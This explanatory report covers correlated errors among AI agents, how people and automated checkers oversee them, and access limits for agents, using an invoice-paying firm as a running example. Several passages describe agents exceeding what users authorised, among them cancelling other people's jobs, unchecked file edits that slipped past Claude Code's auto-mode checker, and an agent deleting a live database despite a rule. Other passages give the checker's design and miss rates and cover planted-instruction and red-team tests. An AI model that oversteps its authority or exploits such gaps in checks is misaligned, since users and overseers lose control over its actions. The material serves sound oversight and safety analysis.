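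Insurers face the same difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, and each has a one in 200 chance of losing $20 million in any month. If the faults are independent, the insurer pays for about one loss every two months. If all the firms use copies with the same fault, the average cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing for years and then owes $2 billion at once.

However, shared faults are easy to detect if someone checks the agent's work as it runs. A random audit of 5% of invoices costs slightly more than it saves when errors are independent. But if every payment is wrong, a reviewer who checks one in 20 and catches 70% of errors will find the first after about 29 payments on average, when the firm has lost about $57,000. Even if the firm waits for three errors before stopping the agent, it loses about $170,000 instead of $20 million. Averaged over good and bad months, the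 audit saves nearly $100,000 a month.

That saving depends on when the audit happens. If the agent pays the whole month's invoices overnight and the reviewer starts in the morning, the audit comes too late to save anything. The firm has to release payments slowly enough for its reviewer to stop them.

### How often models make the same mistakes

The errors of real agents fall somewhere between fully independent and shared by every copy. Researchers estimate how much errors overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

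The largest comparison of errors across models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It covers 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 on another, as well as 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

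Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people working separately would often pick the same one. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models get the same question wrong.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A firm that buys the two best agents on the market may therefore find that their mistakes overlap more than it expected.

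Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express correlation as an *effective number* of independent agents. The average error of $N$ agents with pairwise correlation $r$ is as variable as the average error of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. This follows from the variance formula above. When $r$ is 0, ten agents count as ten, and when $r$ is 1, they count as one. As $N$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so adding agents soon stops helping.

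In one study's main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet in a market on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of five, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

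Begin and colleagues also ran four small models from different developers separately. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, although this number was calculated from the formula, not measured in a market of ten different models.

These results probably overstate the correlation in ordinary work. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and each had only two options, so two agents that are both wrong always give the same answer. Most of the models were also far smaller than the ones companies now use as agents. But size alone may not remove the problem. In one family of models, training them to prefer responses people like raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version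 about nine times larger.

Studies of AI judges (models that grade other models' work) give similar numbers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten judges to compare pairs of answers.

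| Group | Number of agents or judges | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 1.4 |
| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 10 | 2.2 |
| Judges from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| Judges with varied models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 2.6 |
| Open-weight judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 3.5 |

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. When all nine model judges in Kohli's study agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Many of the questions were ambiguous, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. But people's errors on the same questions were less correlated than the models' errors. Ten human annotators provided as much information as four to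 six independent ones.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its judges. In Kohli's study, the best judge roughly matched the panel on one set of questions and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two others. But a firm would need verified answers to find out which judge was best.

### When many organisations use similar models

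Organisations can end up worse off overall when each makes the choice that is best for itself. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for decisions such as hiring. Each firm may do best by adopting the most accurate algorithm, but if they all adopt it, they make the same mistakes, and the overall result can be worse than if each had used its own less accurate method.

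Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real CVs. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If the firms' rankings were independent, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates, so the 20% could include correct judgements that the models shared as well as shared mistakes.

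Not every model of this kind predicts serious harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on welfare loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk there. In hiring, unlike in payments, one firm's loss doesn't trigger another's, though an applicant whom every firm rejects loses a great deal. In financial markets, one agent's action changes the prices that all the others see.

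Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied that case. They split each trading decision into a part that responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they cancel out as more agents trade. If they have an average correlation of $r$ and a variance of $\sigma^2$, then the variance of their average is

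$$\frac{(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{N} + r\,\sigma^2$$

Adding agents doesn't shrink the second term, so it sets a floor on the variance. When seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios, this floor was about half of a single model's variance. Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, and sharing a developer made no significant difference to that similarity.

The researchers then ran simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. When the copies had good information, they stabilised the market, and the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of trading grew. Their reacting in the same way helped in this case.

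The result reversed when every agent received eight misleading comments claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model.

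The evidence that better models make a market riskier is weaker than the title suggests. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent evidence. The market simulations used three models and one asset, with three runs per condition in the misinformation test. The comments also contained an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures whether agents follow planted instructions.

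The experiment shows that shared information can synchronise agents even when they run on different models. If 100 firms' agents read the same online list of supplier bank details, a fraudster can attack all of them at once by changing it.

### A second agent as a backup or checker

An organisation could run a second agent on every task and hold any result on which the two disagree. Suppose both agents fail with probability $p$. The chance that both fail on the same task is

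$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

Dividing by $p$ gives the second agent's miss rate, the share of the first agent's errors that it also makes:

$$p + r(1-p)$$

When errors are rare, the share of the first agent's errors that the second agent misses is almost exactly the correlation between their errors, $r$. If the invoice firm's second agent has an error rate of 0.5% and the two agents' errors are independent, it misses only 0.5% of the first agent's errors. With a correlation of 0.4, it misses about 40%, and with a correlation of 0.7, about 70%.

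Even a weak second check can be worth buying if it is cheap. The firm's $8 human check costs slightly more than it saves, but a second agent costs $0.50 an invoice. With a correlation of 0.4, the second agent prevents about $6 of losses. The two agents disagree on roughly six invoices in 1,000, and settling those at $8 each adds about five cents an invoice. With a correlation of 0.7, the second agent still prevents about $3 of losses. These correlations come from much harder questions, on which models often failed, so the firm would have to measure its own. If the second agent is a copy of the first, it offers almost no protection against the fault that spoils every payment.

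An older form of this idea, called *N-version programming*, is to run several separately written versions of a program and go with the majority. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program without discussing it with each other, and the researchers ran each version on a million random cases. Although 23 of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, the versions failed together far more often than they would by chance, and on some cases eight failed at once.

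In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They obtained 48 working programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

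Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful with coding agents. But one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and groups of three could outvote it. They couldn't outvote the common geometrical mistake when at least two members had made it. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times, but at the 95th percentile voting only reduced the count from 429 to 419. A backup therefore gives good protection against one unusually bad agent but little against a mistake that most agents make.

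Asking for more opinions also helps less when the checkers make the same errors. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five checkers that each gave the wrong verdict about 35% of the time. When their errors were independent, a majority vote was 11 percentage points more accurate than one checker. The gain fell to six points when half of the verdicts were shared, and to zero when all of them were. Sharing errors also made the checkers agree more often, but made their agreement less reliable. With independent errors, at least four of the five agreed on about half of the items, and the verdict they agreed on was right 89% of the time. With fully shared errors, they always agreed and were right 66% of the time.

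Hu and colleagues also compared ways to allocate 5,120 checks. One check on each of 5,120 items gave an accuracy of 60%, and five checks on each of 1,024 items gave 64%. For most firms, that gain would not justify leaving four fifths of the items unchecked. A method that added further checks only when they seemed likely to add information reached 65% on about 1,500 items. It used trial cases with known answers to estimate what each checker would add to the existing verdicts, subtracted an amount for uncertainty, and divided the result by the cost of the check. A less accurate checker can therefore be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. The method could be applied to invoices, but the accuracy figures won't be the same because the simulation's checkers were much worse than a firm would accept.

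When one AI agent reviews another's work, it may accept an error because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found this when they had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when the reviewer sees only the finished work. A code reviewer with no separate statement of what the program should do can only compare the code with itself. For the same reason, an invoice checker should compare each payment with the purchase order, not with the agent's explanation of it.

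Reviewing work is a different task from producing it, however, and a model can sometimes find its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved to contain a security flaw, and identified 70 as vulnerable. All of the code was flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. The models also knew they were looking for security problems, which a general reviewer might not. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) proposes a better test as future work, with known defects planted in realistic code and reviewers that use the same model, a related model or an independent one. Public records rarely reveal which model wrote or reviewed the code, so they can't show how well models find their own mistakes.

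### The case for mixing models

Using different models usually reduces shared errors, but estimates of the reduction vary widely. Begin and colleagues found that correlation fell from 0.68 to 0.40. In *SynthAVE* it was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's study, the gap was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Ron and colleagues' experiment included pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. In 65% of such pairs from the same agent system, both programs failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

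Varying the model may not be enough to prevent shared failures, and a theoretical result helps explain why. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by chance in training from those caused by gaps in the training data. Retraining on the same data can remove chance errors from some of the models, but it can't fill the gaps, so all the models may fail together on cases the data never contained. The proofs cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, not language models, but language models that different developers train on much the same public text could plausibly share gaps in this way.

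An organisation can also try to make copies of one model behave differently. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as a sceptic or a domain expert, which reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Assigning roles is also cheap compared with adding a second vendor. Rewarding copies for being different works less well. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. When the reward was for matching, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%, so using copies is an advantage where agents need to coordinate.

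Mixing models gives up some of the savings from copying. A firm with two models needs two trials, and if each handles half the invoices, each builds up a record half as fast. A fix for one does not fix the other. The second model may also be worse. If it gets 1% of invoices wrong and the first gets 0.5% wrong, giving it half the work costs the firm an extra $50,000 a month.

Splitting the work also makes bad months smaller but more frequent, leaving the average loss unchanged. Suppose the firm divides its invoices equally between two agents, each with an independent one in 200 chance of a month in which it spoils every payment it handles. A bad month now usually costs $10 million instead of $20 million, but happens about twice as often. This lowers the risk of ruin from one month in 200 to one in 40,000 if the firm can survive a $10 million loss but not a $20 million one, but nearly doubles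 the risk if a $5 million loss would bankrupt it.

The firm would do better to have both agents process every invoice and to hold any payment on which they disagree. If the second agent costs $0.50 an invoice, this adds $5,000 a month. When a fault spoils all of one agent's payments, the two disagree on almost every invoice, and the firm can stop after the first few. Knight and Leveson describe older systems that worked this way. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its programs disagreed. Both had a safe state, as the firm does if it can pay a few days late. The arrangement would still fail if both agents read the same corrupted supplier file, so the firm needs a separate source for bank details as well as a separate model.

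## Experiments on human reviewers and automated checkers

The calculations for the invoice firm assumed that a person checking an invoice catches 70% of errors. In experiments, people have caught from 5% to 93% of their targets, depending on what they were looking for, how often it appeared and how long they had been looking.

### Approving an agent's commands one at a time

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for software work. In its manual mode, a developer must approve most commands before they run. In auto mode, an automated checker makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether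 the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were under evaluation, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of them (89%). The checker blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that the checker allowed.

On these numbers, a person would have added little to the checker. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

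Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the checker's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep approving harmless requests stop reading them closely. However, Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more requests, so they may have made up more of the group that saw the command late, which could explain some of the drop.

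Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results while making that product the default. The gap is far too wide to be due to chance, but it could depend on which commands were tested. Clearly dangerous commands are probably the easiest for an automated checker to recognise.

The testers may also have read less carefully than a developer with a real database would, because they worked in a test environment where a destructive command couldn't delete anything of theirs. Some evidence comes from real work, in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

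The tester experiment did not measure the checker's false alarm rate, which is how often it blocks harmless commands. A deployer needs that rate to judge the 89% catch rate, because a checker that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The false alarm rate comes from an earlier test.

### How the automated checker works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. When the agent tries to do something, Claude Code goes through these steps:

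1. It applies the user's own rules and lets read-only actions, such as searching files, run at once. It ignores any rule so broad that almost every command would skip the checker.
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review and reverse those edits later.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a language model that acts as a fast filter. The model answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
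4. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again and reasons through the case before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the checker. The checker also performed better with this shorter record in Anthropic's tests. But it can't look anything up, so if the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the checker can't tell whose job it is.

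In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. If one action in 1,000 oversteps, then over 10,000 actions the second stage avoids about 800 false alarms and lets through about one more harmful action. That is a good trade for routine coding, but it would be a bad one where a single harmful action could cost millions.

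The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only nine missed actions. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sampled actions may also be easier to catch than overreach in general, because Anthropic chose them from actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The sample therefore leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

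In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

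Anthropic tuned the checker to catch honest mistakes and excessive initiative. Supervising a model that might deliberately work against its users is a separate, harder research problem.

### A test with ambiguous instructions

When Anthropic launched the checker, it warned in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that some risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous. To stress-test that weakness, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate*, covering four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other jobs, some belonging to other people, had similar names. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change.

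The agent attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected items it should have left alone. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. The table compares this with Anthropic's figures.

| Test | Harmful actions | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach in real sessions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
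| Commands shown to paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ambiguous requests, actions the checker reviewed (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% | 20% |

Ji and colleagues emphasize that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while the stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side.

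Unchecked file edits explain only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two miss rates. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the checker. Claude Code let those edits through without a check, so all 51 harmful edits went ahead. The checker also missed 70% of the harmful actions it did review.

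Much of the rest probably comes from missing information. Identifying a colleague's job requires the list of jobs, which is among the results that the checker never receives. Its decisions seem to have depended on how risky a command looked. On requests involving production systems or other high-impact targets, the miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, but the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

Auto mode made little difference to the outcome of whole tasks. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without the checker and 42 with it. The test used one model and one run per request. Another language model labelled the actions, and a person who reviewed 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

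The invoice firm would have the same difficulty if it had two suppliers called Smith and told its agent to pay Smith's outstanding invoices. A checker that received only the instruction and the payment couldn't tell whether the agent had paid the right Smith unless it also had access to the purchase orders. Neither 17% nor 81% would be a good estimate of the checker's miss rate. The firm would have to test the checker on its own invoices, including the ambiguous ones.

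Anthropic has changed the checker since April. It now receives more context, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, the changes reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence for the checker, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded without it, a rate that would produce less than one success in 720 attempts on average. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, still exempts most edits in the project folder from the checker.

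### When the final decision stays with a person

A deployer could use an automated checker to flag doubtful actions and leave the decision to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) included this arrangement in an experiment with 113 people who had no software background. Each person supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

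People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped. In a second group, a model let eight actions run and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. The people in that group then approved 46% of those seven. The model alone would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required.

The 59.6% is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, likely because overreach made up more than a third of the requests, the session was short, and the requests described each action in plain language. The two figures also measure different things. In the group that approved everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post about the user's travels. Many people may have wanted the phone call, whereas hardly anyone would want a clearly dangerous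 command to run.

A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. As a result, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve each action. Its members still reported feeling about as much in control as the others. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

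### Accepting wrong recommendations

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect someone who is rested and paying attention. Much of the experimental evidence comes from medicine, where the right answer is often known.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

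| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right, so a firm that tested its reviewers only on correct output wouldn't learn which of them could catch errors. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong far more often than a product in use should be.

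More recent studies have had similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation from 2026, found that residents with more training were much less prone to the bias when a language model estimated breast cancer risk. It involved only about 20 residents, who read written cases rather than images. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a randomised trial also found the bias among physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis.

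Showing the reviewer the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. The invoice firm might therefore do better to have its reviewer work out the payment before seeing the agent's figure.

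### Looking for rare errors

The better an agent gets, the harder its remaining errors may be to catch, because people often miss things they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cited in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

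Giving up too soon is only one reason people miss rare targets. In two experiments in *No stone unturned*, people rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T. They missed it more often when it appeared in 10% of trials than in 50%, though they showed no sign of spending less time on the trials without one. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. On this evidence, a minimum time per check wouldn't ensure that a reviewer was paying attention. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation and false feedback can reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, though a firm could hardly keep giving its staff false feedback.

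These experiments used visual searches, which differ from checking an agent's payments. Targets can also be rarer in real work than in most laboratories. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks. The new invoice agent's error rate, one in 200 payments, is in the same range.

There is little direct evidence on how time pressure affects reviewers. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the combined effect of rare targets and demands for both speed and accuracy as underexplored. It is reasonable to expect hurried reviewers to miss more errors, but the size of that effect on people who check AI output is unknown.

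The invoice firm's plan to check the riskiest fifth of its invoices gains $40,000 a month if reviewers catch 70% of errors, and breaks even if they catch 20%. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the firm would lose about $5,000 a month. Its reviewers should do better than that, because comparing an invoice with a purchase order is slower and more deliberate than approving a command, but the firm can't be sure without measuring how many errors they catch.

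The firm could measure the share of errors reviewers catch by adding invoices with known errors to their queue. If they caught 70 out of 100, the true share would probably be between 60% and 78%. Errors would then be more common in the queue, which might keep reviewers more alert but would make them look better than they are when errors are as rare as usual. Selective review might also keep reviewers more alert, because a reviewer who sees only the riskiest fifth of invoices comes across errors four times as often.

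### Where the work goes when approvals stop

If people are poor at approving an agent's actions one by one, an organisation can reasonably stop asking them to, but it still has to do most of the checking in some other way. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this the reduced-supervision paradox: an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but then depends more on the systems that replace human supervision.

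Some of the work shifts to before the agent starts, when someone has to decide what it may access or change and which actions need confirmation. While the agent runs, the system has to keep records and be able to stop the agent before a consequential step. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage, and people the agent has affected need a way to challenge what it did. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the remaining human checks should come just before actions that are hard to reverse.

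In auto mode, an administrator lists the services that the checker should trust, and a developer reviews finished changes instead of approving commands. According to Anthropic, a user can tell the agent not to publish any code until it has been reviewed, and the checker will enforce this by rereading the conversation before each decision. But if the conversation grows so long that the software condenses it, the instruction may be lost and the checker may stop enforcing it. A formal rule that forbids the action doesn't have this weakness.

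Shi and DiFranzo looked for evidence of the replacement systems in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. They recorded whether each document clearly described a given function.

| Function | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
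| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Many more documents mentioned these functions vaguely, including forty that referred to human review or something similar without making clear when it happened or which actions it covered. One person did most or all of the coding, and the sample favoured documents with plenty of technical detail. The counts don't measure what deployed systems do in private, but they suggest that a buyer who reads a vendor's public material will learn much more about how the agent acts than about who can stop it.

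Good records can also give a false sense of control. If the invoice agent wrongly rejects a supplier's invoice, the firm may have a complete log of the decision, while the supplier knows only that no money has arrived. The log won't help correct the error unless the supplier can reach someone who can find the entry and release the payment.

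## Limits on what an agent may do

An organisation can also limit what its agent can do, so that an error nobody catches does less damage. In the invoice firm's cost formula, a check lowers the miss rate, while a limit lowers the loss per error or the number of errors the agent can make before someone stops it.

Suppose a fraudster takes control of the invoice agent and redirects every payment to a new bank account. The firm pays about 500 invoices each working day, so at $2,000 each it loses $1 million a day. Now suppose its bank lets the agent make at most 25 payments a day to accounts the firm has never paid before. Then

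$$\text{worst loss} = 25 \times \$2{,}000 \times \text{days until someone notices}$$

If the firm takes three days to notice, it loses $150,000 instead of $3 million. It also has to cap the size of each payment, or the fraudster could send larger ones.

This calculation doesn't use the agent's error rate or the reviewer's miss rate, which are the numbers a firm knows least about when its agent is less verified. But the cap does nothing about the 50 or so ordinary mistakes the agent makes each month. Limits can therefore replace checking as protection against rare, large losses, but they are a poor substitute for it against routine errors.

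A limit is only reliable if something other than the model enforces it. If the 25-payment limit is only written in the agent's instructions, the agent may misread it or planted text may override it. The limit holds regardless of the agent's behaviour if the bank refuses the 26th payment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* applies the same principle to software, requiring that permissions be checked in the tool gateway (the program that passes the agent's commands to its tools) and not only stated in the prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges.

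### The main limits

| Limit | What enforces it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access settings on each database, mailbox and bank account | The agent stops at cases nobody foresaw |
| Separate test and live systems | Different accounts and networks | Changes go live later |
| Spending and rate caps | The bank or service that carries out the action | Genuine work waits on busy days |
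| Reversible actions | Backups, version histories and delayed payments | Delay and storage |
| Two-person approval | A system in which no account can both create and release a payment | Staff time |
| A way to stop all copies | A central service that can cancel every agent's credentials | Good work stops too |

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders and create payments, but not to change suppliers' bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call an agent a *confused deputy* when someone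 without authority tricks it into misusing its authority.

An organisation can also limit access by time and by operation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, recommends that credentials for high-stakes work last only as long as the task. Permissions can be as narrow as reading certain rows of a database. If an agent gives part of its task to another agent, it should pass on only the access that part requires. The drawback is that somebody has to work out in advance what access each task needs.

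Separate test and live systems let an agent try out changes without putting the live system at risk. The agent's account works only on the test copy, and a different process, with its own credentials, moves approved changes to the live system. A written rule against touching live data is a weak substitute. An agent deleted a Replit customer's live database despite such a rule.

Caps should apply to all copies of an agent combined. If each of 100 copies may spend $10,000 a day, together they can spend $1 million a day. Caps are also useful for messages, computing time and storage, which an agent can use up without spending money directly.

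A delay can make an irreversible action reversible. If the firm holds each payment for a day, anyone who spots a fault before it goes out can cancel the payment, and one day matters little to a supplier on 30-day terms. Tomašev and colleagues also use reversibility to decide how a system should respond to failure. If a reversible task fails, the system can reassign it automatically, but if a critical, irreversible task fails, the system should stop immediately or call in a person.

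The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve it when the stakes are high. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them adds little protection. People who approve requests all day stop reading them closely, so the firm should save human approval for a few unusual payments. At $8 per approval, approving 2% of invoices costs $1,600 a month, compared with $80,000 for all of them.

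To stop every copy at once, an organisation needs a complete list of what is running, including any agents or background programs that its agents have started. It then cancels their credentials, which works even if an agent ignores a message to stop. Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic circuit breaker that cancels credentials along a chain of agents when one behaves suspiciously. A false alarm that sent the invoice firm back to using clerks for a day would cost it about $5,750 extra, assuming it still had enough clerks.

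### Agents with hardly any limits

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents that had few of these protections. They gave the agents email accounts, access to a chat server, file storage and unrestricted command access, in some cases with administrator rights. The agents could use any tool and rewrite their own operating instructions. One important limit was that each agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, away from anyone's personal files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

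The table lists some of the failures, along with limits that would probably have reduced the damage.

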